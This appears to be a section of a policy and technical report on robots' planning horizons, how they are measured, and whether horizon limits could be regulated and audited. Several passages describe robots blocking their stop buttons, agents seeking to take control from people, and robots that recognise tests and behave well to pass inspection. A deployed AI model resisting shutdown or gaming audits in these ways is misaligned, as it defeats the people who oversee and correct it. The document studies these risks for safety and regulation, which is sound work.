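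The robot would also need a harmless task that takes the same effort and helps after the same delay, such as spending five seconds opening a door that it will need a minute later. A robot that leaves both the door and the button alone may be unable to plan that far ahead, which is the difficulty with Heath's results. A robot that opens the door but leaves the button alone would be more reassuring. The researchers should also test a trained network with no explicit planner, with and without its memory, because it may have learned to plan internally.

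Whether the robot blocks the button depends as much on when it can move the crate as on the delay before shutdown. If it could move the crate at any time, it could wait until the person was five seconds from pressing the button. It would then lose only five seconds of work by blocking the button, and a planner with no discounting and no terminal value would do so with any horizon over ten seconds. If a test let the robot move the crate only at the start, a 30-second limit would look safe, even though the same robot would block the button if it could move the crate later.

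The break-even points in such a simulation would apply to a real robot only if the real robot's rewards and delays were similar. How often the simulated robot blocked the button would be an even worse guide to a real robot's behavior, because that depends on whether training had taught the robot what the button does. A robot that left the button alone in simulation might behave differently after a few months of work among people who regularly switched it off.

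## Planning horizons in working robots, vehicles and plants

The controllers that move real robots still plan only about a second ahead, and published figures show little sign of this growing. Instead of lengthening the horizon, some designers use a planner only during training and put a trained network on the robot, while others use a language model to choose what the robot does next. Both changes make the horizon H a less reliable measure of how far ahead the whole machine looks.

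### Published horizons

How far ahead a controller needs to plan depends largely on how fast the body moves. In *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion*, Patrizi, Rizzardo and colleagues (2026) simulated four-legged robots that keep a foot in the air for 0.6 seconds at each step. Their controller can schedule a step to begin in 0.12 seconds, so the foot lands in 0.72 seconds, just inside the 0.9-second planning horizon. Centauro, their 120-kilogram robot with wheels on its legs, steps more slowly, keeping a foot in the air for 0.8 seconds, and plans 1.5 seconds ahead.

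HyPer-2, the two-legged robot in *Right Model, Right Time*, stands on each foot for half a second and plans 0.6 seconds ahead. Five of its planner's ten steps cover the first tenth of a second, and the other five cover the remaining half second. The robot needs 50 to 100 new commands a second to walk stably, so at the higher rate the computer has 10 milliseconds to make each plan.

The table puts these figures beside others from earlier sections.

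| Machine | Horizon | Tested on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm avoiding a rod | 0.5 s | real arm | *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation*, 2025 |
| Unitree H1 humanoid | 0.5 s | real robot | Zhang, Howell and colleagues, 2025 |
| HyPer-2, 22 kg, two legs | 0.6 s | simulation | *Right Model, Right Time*, 2026 |
| Four-legged robots, 50 to 80 kg | 0.9 s | simulation | Patrizi and colleagues, 2026 |
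| Dancing humanoids | 1.2 s | real robots | Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026 |
| Centauro, 120 kg | 1.5 s | real robot | Patrizi and colleagues, 2026 |
| Safety filter for a parking car | 1 to 2 s | simulation | Jun and Joa, 2026 |
| Car overtaking in town | 3.5 s | worked example | Pek and Althoff, 2018 |

All of these figures come from research. Unitree sells the H1, but researchers wrote the software that plans half a second ahead, and a customer's robot may run quite different software. The table therefore shows what engineers find useful and is only indirect evidence about products.

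Cars need longer horizons than walking robots because they take longer to stop. For the same reason, a fast drone needs a longer horizon than a slow one, unless its designer adds a terminal safe set.

Industrial plants work on a much longer timescale. Suppose a data center's pumps use more electricity as soon as they speed up, but the servers get cooler only 20 minutes later. A controller with a ten-minute horizon and no terminal cost would count the extra electricity but not the cooling, so it would leave the pumps at their lowest setting while the servers overheated. A workable controller has to plan more than 20 minutes ahead, over a thousand times the H1's horizon, yet it could still be a simple program that models only pumps and temperatures. A horizon in seconds is therefore a poor measure of how much a machine can scheme, and a cap that suited a humanoid would make the cooling controller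 useless.

The walking robots plan 0.5 to 1.5 seconds ahead, but the longer horizons belong mostly to slower or heavier robots and more demanding movements, so they are not evidence of a trend over time. A better test is whether engineers make robots plan further ahead when they have the computing power to do so, and in one recent project they had enough but chose not to.

### Planners that stay in the laboratory

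*Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that could handle horizons of up to 400 steps while thousands of simulated robots trained in parallel. The researchers chose a horizon of ten steps, enough for one complete cycle of the robot's walk, and left the planner off the finished robot.

The robot is Themis V2, a humanoid built by Westwood Robotics. In training, 4,096 simulated copies practice at once. Ten times a second, an MPC planner predicts how each copy's center of mass, momentum and foot forces should develop over the coming gait cycle. The program compares each copy's actual motion at a given moment with five predictions that the planner made for that moment at different times, and rewards a close match. The most recent prediction counts for 50 percent of the comparison and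 the oldest for 3 percent, because predictions made further in advance are less accurate.

Training took less than six hours, and the researchers then put only the policy network on the robot. Fifty times a second, the network reads the joint angles and speeds, the body's tilt and rotation, its own last command, a clock marking the phase of the gait, and the speed requested by a person with a joystick. It then outputs a target for each of the robot's 29 joints. The robot kept walking with an unfamiliar 10-kilogram load, recovered from pushes, and pushed a 290-kilogram cart, about eight times its own weight.

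Li and colleagues also trained policies with longer MPC horizons. The table gives the error in following a requested speed, and the largest push the robot could recover from, averaged here over the eight directions they tested.

| MPC horizon in training | Forward error (m/s) | Sideways error (m/s) | Average largest push (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no MPC | 0.161 | 0.157 | 253 |
| 10 steps | 0.128 | 0.133 | 319 |
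| 30 steps | 0.144 | 0.134 | 294 |
| 50 steps | 0.132 | 0.151 | 322 |

Guidance from a planner helped at every horizon length, but horizons beyond one gait cycle brought no steady improvement. Some lookahead was necessary, since the forward error rose to 0.190, worse than with no MPC, when the reward used only the planner's prediction for the next step. The push results are less reliable than the speed results because the paper gives both 100 and 250 newtons, in separate comparisons, for what appears to be the same ten-step policy pushed from the same side.

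The finished robot carries only the trained policy network, so it has no planning horizon to limit. An MPC planner and a value function (the critic) both influenced the policy during training, but an inspector would find neither in the robot's software. The critic shaped the policy by estimating future reward in simulated episodes of up to 20 seconds. Capping the MPC horizon during training would not have capped the policy's effective horizon, because the critic counts rewards separately.

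The planner's influence is even harder to trace in *MPC-Injection* (Xing, Ree and Plancher, 2026), which leaves the reward unchanged and adds recordings of an MPC controller to the experience from which the policy learns. Without the recordings, a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, learned to reach the requested speed by vibrating its legs. When recordings of trotting made up a quarter of the experience, it learned a regular trot in all five training runs. When the researchers used recordings of bounding instead, it learned to bound.

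The reward did not specify a gait, so nobody could have predicted the trot or the bound from the reward alone. The planner influenced the robot's gait through the recorded data. If a planner with a long horizon produced such recordings, the policy might pick up behavior that makes sense only over that horizon. Xing and colleagues did not test this, and their results suggest a limit to it, since the policy did not learn regular gaits when recordings made up half or more of its experience. The policy also chooses its own actions instead of copying the recorded ones.

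Losing the horizon setting does little harm in a walking policy like the one on Themis, because none of the 98 numbers its network receives describes a person, a room or a stop button. The network has no measurement of the cart, even when the robot is pushing it. Its only record of the past is its last command, and its clock gives only the phase of its gait. A network with these inputs cannot plan to keep people from pressing its stop button, however its designers trained it. An inspector could check the list of inputs much more easily than the effective horizon of a neural network.

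That protection disappears when the same network also receives camera images and written instructions, and it doesn't cover whatever replaces the person with the joystick.

### Reasons to keep the planner on the robot

Some designers still run MPC on the finished machine. Moore, Lee and Chen (2026), in *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, trained a neural network to predict how a Unitree Go2 moves, then used it in a planner that ran while the robot walked. They made the robot gallop, balance on its hind legs and walk on three legs by changing the planner's costs and constraints, without further training. An engineer would usually have to retrain a learned policy to change its behavior this much.

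This flexibility also helps with safety, because people can read and correct a working planner's cost function and change its horizon. The difficulty is computing time. The planner of Moore and colleagues took about 8 milliseconds per plan in simulation, and on the real robot they ran it on a workstation connected by cable, whereas the trained network that guides Centauro takes a third of a millisecond on the robot's own computer.

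Engineers often give computing time as a reason to keep H small. It is equally a reason to replace the planner with a trained policy, which has no H. A rule that capped planners' horizons but did not cover trained policies would give designers another reason to switch, since a robot without a planner would comply automatically.

Centauro combines the two methods. An MPC controller plans the whole body's movement 20 times a second. Above it, a trained network decides four times a second how fast the body should move and when each foot should leave the ground. Patrizi and colleagues added the network because trying every possible order of footsteps takes too long for real-time planning.

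The controller also penalizes body speed and unusual postures in the last sixth of every plan, which encourages plans to end with the robot nearly at rest and standing normally. This resembles a terminal safe set, but other terms in the objective can outweigh the penalty. Centauro's 1.5-second horizon applies only to the lower layer. The researchers trained the upper layer on a task with no fixed end, so how far ahead it looks depends on its value function. It has little need to look far ahead, because it only has to reach a point at most five meters away.

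### What gives the orders

In a car, the upper layer is a route planner. It searches a road map for the best way to the destination and passes the next stretch of road to a motion planner that looks a few seconds ahead. The route planner plans hours ahead, but this is harmless because it can choose only among roads.

Robots increasingly have a more versatile upper layer. In some research systems, this layer is a learned model of the robot's own skills. In *LUCID* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), for example, a simulated humanoid learns from imagined sequences which skill to use next. In several commercial systems, the upper layer is a model trained on text and images, which can take into account almost anything people write about.

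Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a model of this kind. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it can tell a robot when to move on to the next task, check whether the last one succeeded and suggest corrections. In one test, the model had to identify the right moment to do something, such as stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3 percent, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. Google also says that robots need responses within a second to operate safely. This requirement covers only reaction time, so a model that meets it may still be pursuing a goal hours away.

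A second type of model carries out the work by turning images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced Google DeepMind's version and presents it as a system for controlling a whole humanoid and for teamwork between robots. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's own results for the humanoid Apollo, which varied widely by task. Apollo picked objects up from a shelf in 76.3 percent of attempts and from the floor in 45.7 percent. With a more dexterous pair of hands, it succeeded 92 percent of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 percent of the time at screwing one in.

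Three and a half months later, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version as the company's most capable model of this type. A more capable robot does not necessarily plan further ahead. A robot packing parts in a factory, for example, repeats a short job and could work a whole shift without planning beyond the part in its hand.

General-purpose language models can now do the work of both layers. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave several of them control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

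A language model has no horizon setting. If it writes "first clear the table, then fetch the boxes", its plan covers however long those jobs take, and one more sentence can extend it by a day. The notes also carry memory from one attempt to the next. Unlike a value function, they are in plain language, so a supervisor can read them, delete them or check them for plans that go beyond the job. But the notes may not contain everything that influences the model. The Sokoban-playing networks described in the previous section hold plans in their internal activity, with no written record.

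Engineers can restrict such a model by letting it choose only from a menu of movements they have approved. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 25 percent of attempts at a simple object-selection test. When it controlled the arms directly from camera images, it succeeded in 90 percent of attempts at a harder test, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software.

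This is a small test by a company that sells AI training data, and a better menu might have produced better results. Still, it illustrates the kind of pressure to expect if the argument about competition is right. The arrangement that was easiest to supervise worked worst, so a company choosing an arrangement on performance would give the model direct control.

### Longer jobs without longer plans

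Reports that robots are doing longer jobs do not show that they are planning further ahead. A job can take a long time because the robot is slow, repeats a short routine, or keeps failing. RoboColiseum, a set of simulated tests for robots, provides an example of repeated failure. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report on the results, describes what happened when the testers removed parts of a system that uses a language model to control a robot.

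The complete system succeeded in 90 percent of a set of instruction-following tasks. It averaged 16.7 planning decisions and 32.5 minutes per task, or almost two minutes per decision. When the testers removed the feedback about how far each movement had missed its target, the robot made more mistakes, which raised the averages to 35.6 decisions and 58.3 minutes per task. Success fell to 80 percent.

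For almost any long job, a robot also needs to remember what has already happened. The complete system succeeded in all four layouts of a task that involved putting a block in a box, but in only two without a record of its earlier actions. In the other two, it picked up the block but then repeated the same failed movement. This kind of memory is different from looking further into the future, but a safety rule that shortened it would interfere with ordinary work in the same way.

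Physical skill accounts for much of the recent progress. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts. Both tasks are short and require delicate handling of soft materials.

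A few of XDOF's tasks do require some planning. In one, the robot has to pull a towel toward itself to reach a toy lying on the far end. This is a real case like the earlier example of fetching a tool, because moving the towel is useful only for the next step. 量子位 reports clear progress on this task as well. But the robot reaches the toy within the same short task, so its success can't show whether events hours away affect the model's choices.

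### Whether competition pushes designers past a limit

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines the results of many robot tests into an index. In November 2026, nine of the ten best systems on the index were less than three months old. General-purpose language models held the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On the five tests that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in the next three months.

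Companies pay attention to these results. After XDOF published its figures, OpenAI's developer account shared them, and its president, Greg Brockman, publicly praised the model's robotics performance. A designer whose robot could not use the newest models would have fallen far behind in a single season. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it has an interest in making the competition between models look exciting, but XDOF's tests on real robots show similarly rapid improvement.

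These rankings measure task success, not H. Some of the tasks are long, such as parcel sorting in RoboColiseum, at which Google's Gemini 4 Argon did especially well even though it came last of the four language models overall. If planning further ahead helps with such tasks, competition will favor it in whichever part of the machine is easiest to change. So far that has been the upper layer, because a company can replace the language model that directs a robot without changing the controller that keeps it upright.

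There is little sign that commercial competition is lengthening the horizons of motion planners. Li and colleagues had a planner that could look 40 times further ahead and found no use for the extra distance. There is much better evidence that competition leads companies to put general-purpose models in charge of robots, and those models have no horizon to cap. Companies adopted them because they work better, not to get around a safety limit, and the loss of a horizon setting is a side effect.

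The advertised improvements also only partly support the claim. In July 2026, Google DeepMind said its robot model could complete complex tasks and work in teams. In November, it emphasized dexterity, reliability and safety. A factory has more use for a robot that packs nearly every part correctly than for one that can organize next week's work, because the factory's managers and existing software already organize that work.

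Several practical considerations favor short plans or simple upper layers:

- **Delay.** Almost two minutes per decision is far too slow for a robot that might fall over, and Toropov had to adapt the setup to the language model's response time. Delay keeps the language model out of the fastest control loop, but it does not stop it from setting distant goals.
- **Cost.** Each of Toropov's attempts with direct control cost about $5. Playground projects that within a year the best system could finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test for about $12 each, which would still be expensive for putting away a cup.
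- **Reliability.** The language models in RoboColiseum did worse than a specialized robot policy at general handling tasks such as opening doors and pouring. They also did worse when the testers added noise to the camera images or covered part of the lens.

Liability may be another reason for shorter planning horizons. A company that has to explain an injury in court is better off with a controller whose cost function and constraints its engineers can read. But fear of liability does not always favor a shorter horizon, because a vehicle that doesn't look far enough ahead can also cause accidents.

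All of these reasons for short plans except liability are likely to weaken as models become faster, cheaper and more dependable, and judging by the figures from the last three months of the index, this could happen quickly. They are therefore a poor basis for expecting robots' plans to still be short in a few years. Testing the claim about competition directly would require a company that had capped its robots' effective horizon for safety and then faced a rival that had not.

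### What a maker's documents can show

Working out a robot's effective horizon requires knowing the discount factor γ, a setting of the training program that is not visible in the robot's performance or finished software. Two walking policies trained with different values of γ can have the same number of weights, arranged in the same way, and the file does not record which value the developers used.

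If a policy makes 50 decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away is 500 steps in the future. Training discounts that reward to less than a millionth of its value if the discount factor γ is 0.97, but only to 61 percent if γ is 0.999.

A published discount factor also means little without the decision rate. With γ at 0.99, the horizon, 1/(1−γ), is 100 steps. That is two seconds for a network like the one on Themis, which makes 50 decisions a second, but 25 seconds for one like Centauro's upper layer, which makes four. A company could therefore make its robot's horizon about 12 times as long by slowing its decision rate, and still truthfully say that it had left the discount factor unchanged.

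The most informative documents would be training records that give the reward function, discount factor, decision rate, episode length and source of any recorded data. The robot's maker has all of these for a policy it trained from scratch. If it instead rents a language model from another company, it lacks them, because the model's developer chose how to train it and can replace it with a new version at any time. The maker can still test the robot's behavior, control the model's sensor inputs and memory, and restrict the commands that reach the motors, but it cannot set how far ahead the model plans.

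## Whether a horizon limit could be written into rules and checked

Neither the main European safety laws for robots nor the international standard for industrial robots limits how far ahead a machine may plan. Two proposals come closer, though neither mentions H. One would ban capable machines that pursue goals over long periods, and the other would limit how much a machine does before a person checks it.

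### A ban on long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published *Regulating advanced artificial agents* in *Science* in 2024. The paper proposes that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. It defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon.

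The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-run reward. If people can withhold the reward, the agent has a strong incentive to take control away from them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio also co-wrote, adds that any plan to take control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen acknowledged that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent". The definition covers machines that nobody yet knows how to make safe, including some that might do no harm.

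Cohen and his co-authors do not think tests can show that such an agent is safe. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a statement from the Berkeley research center where Cohen worked, argues that testers would have to give a machine the chance to escape human control to find out whether it would. They could simulate that chance, but a machine that recognized the simulation would behave well in order to be released. Cohen expects such simulations to work on weaker machines, perhaps for years, and then to fail on the first machine that recognizes them.

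This argument makes passing a test less informative, but failing one is still evidence of danger. Russell said in February 2026 that AI systems' behavior in tests was producing "flashing warning signals", according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026). The argument applies to some robots much more than others. A controller that receives only joint angles and a requested speed cannot distinguish a test from ordinary work, but a language model that directs a robot might.

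To enforce the ban, regulators would list dangerous capabilities and estimate the resources needed to train an agent that had them. They would then forbid long-term planning agents trained with at least that many resources. Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting. In the interview, Cohen suggested the computation used in training as a crude measure of capability, but did not settle on a threshold. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, because their actions would be no more effective than a person's. He accepted that the ban would also stop some harmless systems.

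*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers, quotes the proposed ban and treats it as a serious proposal, but recommends only "great caution". A 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams discusses a bill by US Congress members Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would bar systems surpassing human cognition and performance. The article itself calls for limits on what AI agents are allowed to do. Neither the bill nor those limits would regulate how far ahead an agent plans.

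### Whether the ban would cover a short-horizon planner

TD-MPC2 simulates only three steps, but it produces plans and selects among them using its value function's estimates of long-term results. A planner like this fits the definition if its value function covers a long enough period, however small H is. In this respect, the definition is better than a cap on H.

The definition does not say how long a "long time horizon" is. A regulator also cannot simply set a maximum γ, because the same value can produce a horizon of two seconds in a walking robot and about four days in a plant that makes one decision an hour.

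The words "designed to produce plans" could also cause disputes. The Themis humanoid's trained policy outputs one set of joint targets at a time, so its maker could argue that it produces no plans. The Sokoban network plans even though nobody designed it to. Cohen would probably include policies trained for long-run reward, since he calls long-horizon reinforcement learning agents the central example, but a court might read the definition more narrowly.

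The ban wouldn't cover most robots anyway, because they are not capable enough to threaten humanity. A warehouse robot could learn to block its stop button with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train a large language model. If a language model directed the robot, the ban might cover the model, but Cohen's exemption for imitators makes this uncertain. In 2024, he described chatbots as hybrids that are technically reinforcement learners but are capable mainly because they imitate human text.

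A rule for robots could instead forbid training or directing a machine with anything that depends on events more than T seconds after each action, except for constraints that keep the machine able to stop. The rule would cover value functions, reward shaping and subgoals. T would have to be much longer for a cooling plant than for a humanoid. The rule would also exclude some useful products. Cohen said people could build the boxed agent he helped design, which ignores everything after its current episode, but that its isolation would be inconvenient for some commercial uses.

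### Limiting actions instead of foresight

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent takes in a row without a person's involvement. Osogami argues that limits on training computation miss agents that get much of their ability from computation they do while running. That computation is hard to measure because an agent can store its results and reuse them.

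In the simplest version, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk. After T actions, it must stop or consult a person. Developers would give the regulator a list of the actions the agent may take, the maximum number in a row, their method of counting actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Different types of agent would have different limits. British law already contains a similar idea of autonomy. The schedule *Advanced robotics* defines it as the ability to perform actions independently of human control.

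Osogami's limit and a horizon limit would restrict different machines. A robot that plans a year ahead could comply with Osogami's limit if it checks in every ten seconds, but one that works alone for an hour could break it even if it plans only half a second ahead.

Osogami's limit would help with the warehouse robot described earlier, which improves its equipment every minute and never carries a box. A seven-minute horizon does not prevent this, but a limit of ten improvements would bring in a person when the robot had reached about six times its original speed. The limit is less useful against a short series of actions with a long-lasting benefit. A robot that makes ten decisions a second could push a crate in front of its stop button in 50 actions, and might do so before anyone checked on it.

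Counting the actions is a problem too. A robot that sends 50 commands a second sends 180,000 in an hour, but its maker could describe the same hour as a single action, "clear the warehouse". Osogami would let developers leave out steps with negligible outside effects, such as internal reasoning. A regulator would still have to define what counts as one action for a robot, because every motor command moves something.

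It would also be difficult to show that every shorter sequence is safe. Ten permitted actions make 100,000 possible sequences of five. Osogami judges sequences without regard to the starting situation because an agent can observe only part of it. But the same swing of a robot's arm may be safe in an empty room and dangerous beside a person. Osogami leaves open how to make sure that an agent stops at its limit, and has no solution for agents that happen to work toward the same result without communicating.

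### What robot rules require now

The table gives the dates for the main rules as they stood in December 2026. None of them limits the planning horizon.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| ISO 10218, for industrial robots | revised in 2025 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses listed in the Act | applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in certain products | applies from 2 August 2028 |
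| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | must apply by 2 August 2028 |

Part 1 of the international standard ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, including safe design, measures to reduce risk, and information for users. Part 2 covers installing robots in a workplace, from design to disposal. The usual safeguards are protective stops, limits on speed and force, and a minimum separation between robots and people. Part 1 does not apply to consumer, service, medical or military robots, so it does not cover a humanoid that does housework.

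The standard also changes slowly. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) reports that the revision took nearly eight years and was the first major one since 2011. Leading robot systems now change within months, so a standard that named particular planning methods would soon be out of date.

The Machinery Regulation sets health and safety requirements for how manufacturers design and build machines, including autonomous robots and machines whose behavior changes as they learn (Mahler, 2024, *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*). Annex III requires the control systems of such machines to keep them within their defined task and movement space. Of these rules, this one comes closest to limiting long-range schemes. A parcel-sorting robot that blocked its stop button would be acting outside its task, however far ahead it planned. The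 rule prohibits such behavior but provides no method for inspectors to predict it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and changed how they affect machinery. EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety organization, explains that the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machines. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on matters such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale.

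The new requirements may not cover the part of a robot that plans furthest ahead. They apply to AI that serves as a safety component or is itself a regulated machine. Under the 2026 regulation, a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems meant only for automation, convenience or better performance. A language model that chooses a robot's next job is meant for automation, so its supplier could argue that it is not a safety component.

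### What an auditor would have to inspect

An auditor checking a horizon limit would need the robot's software, the program that trained it and the company's development records. The table shows what the auditor could learn from each.

| Item | What the code or records show | What the auditor must infer from behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon, H | its value, if the robot has a planner | whether a trained network plans further ahead |
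| Discount factor, γ | its value in the training program, and the decision rate | how much delayed rewards affect the finished robot |
| Terminal cost | the formula, or the presence of a network | how far ahead a network's estimates reach |
| Training data for the terminal cost | its source and the length of the recordings | what the network learned from it |
| Reward shaping | the reward formula | whether a complicated formula contains a forecast |
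| Source of subgoals | which program or person sends them | how distant a language model's aims are |
| Memory between runs | stored files and notes | whether erasing them changes what the robot does |
| Choice between trained versions | how the company chose which version to keep | whether the choice favored long-range behavior |

A few of these items can mislead. A terminal cost of zero is weak evidence, because the stage cost can hold the same information. Training data may also contain no rewards, as in the TwoRoom experiment. Osogami points out that an agent can find a good plan by searching and then train its network to produce the whole plan in one step. An auditor who examined only the finished network would find no sign of the search.

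Memory can change an agent's effective horizon even if its network stays the same. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that an AI agent behaves as if it discounts the future, and that people can measure this. The paper models the discount factor as something the agent's operator can adjust while the agent runs, through its memory, its length of service and the role its instructions describe. An auditor of a robot directed by a language model would therefore have to read the instructions and stored notes as well as the code.

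The last item is on the list because of an experiment by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They set γ to 0, so the agents should have optimized only for the present reward. At each step, an agent chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its immediate reward by half a point but lowered its reward at the next step by a full point, so only an agent that took future rewards into account should have cooperated.

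Agents trained the ordinary way almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then trained groups of agents together, regularly replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Many of these agents learned to cooperate, even though γ was still 0, because agents that had cooperated earlier scored higher and were copied more often. A robot maker that repeatedly copied its best-performing software to the rest of its fleet could have the same effect without changing any horizon setting.

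Q-learning, another common learning method, also produced cooperation without selection. With γ at 0 and no copying, its agents cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. These agents usually repeated their last action, so they mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, which scored 0, and defection follow defection, which lost half a point. Cooperation could therefore look about as good as defection. An auditor who found γ = 0 in the code would have been wrong to conclude that these agents acted as if only the present mattered.

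An auditor could inspect most of these items only with a legal right to see a company's training records. European law offers a partial model. The 2026 regulation lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to give access to their AI systems, explain them and keep relevant data. The Office can also appoint outside experts. These powers do not cover every robot, because national authorities remain responsible for some sectors.

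### A test with a delayed payoff

The auditor cannot tell from records how far ahead a trained network looks, so they would also need to test the robot. The simplest test is to offer the robot a chance to give up some reward now for a larger one that arrives only after the declared limit.

Suppose a robot sorts a parcel every five seconds and earns one unit of reward for each. Its maker declares that nothing more than 60 seconds ahead affects its choices. The auditor installs a lever that takes 20 seconds to pull, time in which the robot could have sorted four parcels. Some time after the robot starts pulling, a chute delivers a batch of sorted parcels that earns a large reward. The robot gets one chance to pull the lever in each trial, and nothing happens in the meantime to suggest progress.

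The table compares a robot that obeys the limit with one that makes ten decisions a second and uses a γ of 0.999. It assumes that both choose perfectly and that the first does not discount rewards within its 60-second limit.

| Delay | Reward for the batch | Robot that obeys the limit | Robot with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 40 | pulls lever | pulls lever |
| 2 minutes | 40 | keeps sorting | pulls lever |
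| 10 minutes | 40 | keeps sorting | keeps sorting |
| 10 minutes | 4,000 | keeps sorting | pulls lever |

With a two-minute delay, the batch is worth 12 discounted units to the second robot and pulling the lever loses it 3.5, so it pulls the lever, which shows that it breaks the limit. With a ten-minute delay, the same batch is worth only 0.1 units, so the robot doesn't pull the lever. The auditor has to try large rewards as well as long delays, or a robot that discounts the future will appear to obey the limit even when it doesn't.

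The 30-second trial checks that the robot can use the lever and knows what it does. The auditor should also include a lever that delivers nothing, in case the robot pulls levers out of habit. Because the prize is only a batch of parcels, the auditor can learn whether a robot looks too far ahead without giving it a chance to do harm. This avoids part of the dilemma that Cohen and his co-authors describe.

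Passing the test would still be weak evidence. Krueger and colleagues note that an agent may ignore an incentive because it lacks the ability, has had too little training or happened not to find it. They used extremely simple tasks to reduce this problem. In their more complicated simulation of a news service, programs changed their audience more when the best ones were copied than under ordinary training, but only if their predictions were more than 60 percent accurate. A weak robot might pass a test that a later, more capable version would fail.

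The robot also needs practice to learn that the lever is worth pulling. A robot whose network no longer changes may never learn this, however far ahead it plans in its usual work. If the auditor lets the maker train the robot on the lever, the maker could instead train it to leave levers alone. A surprise test prevents this, but the robot must then work out what the lever does from instructions or past experience, which only some robots can do.

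Even many trials leave some doubt. If a robot leaves the lever alone in 100 independent trials, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that it would pull the lever in fewer than about 3 percent of similar trials. The result is much weaker evidence of what the robot would do in a different situation, such as when someone reaches for its off switch.

A robot could fail the test without planning too far ahead. The Q-learning agents acted as if they cared about the future because of a quirk in how they learned. A language model might pull the lever because people in its training text usually accept good bargains. A regulator would have to decide whether to count such cases as violations. Counting them would make sense if the rule is meant to prevent certain behavior, whatever causes it.

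Deliberate cheating is a risk mainly with robots that can recognize a test. A robot that looks months ahead might leave the lever alone to pass the inspection and be released next month, and so get the same result as a robot that obeys the limit. A robot that truly ignores everything after 60 seconds has no reason to give up a reward now for the sake of being released next month.
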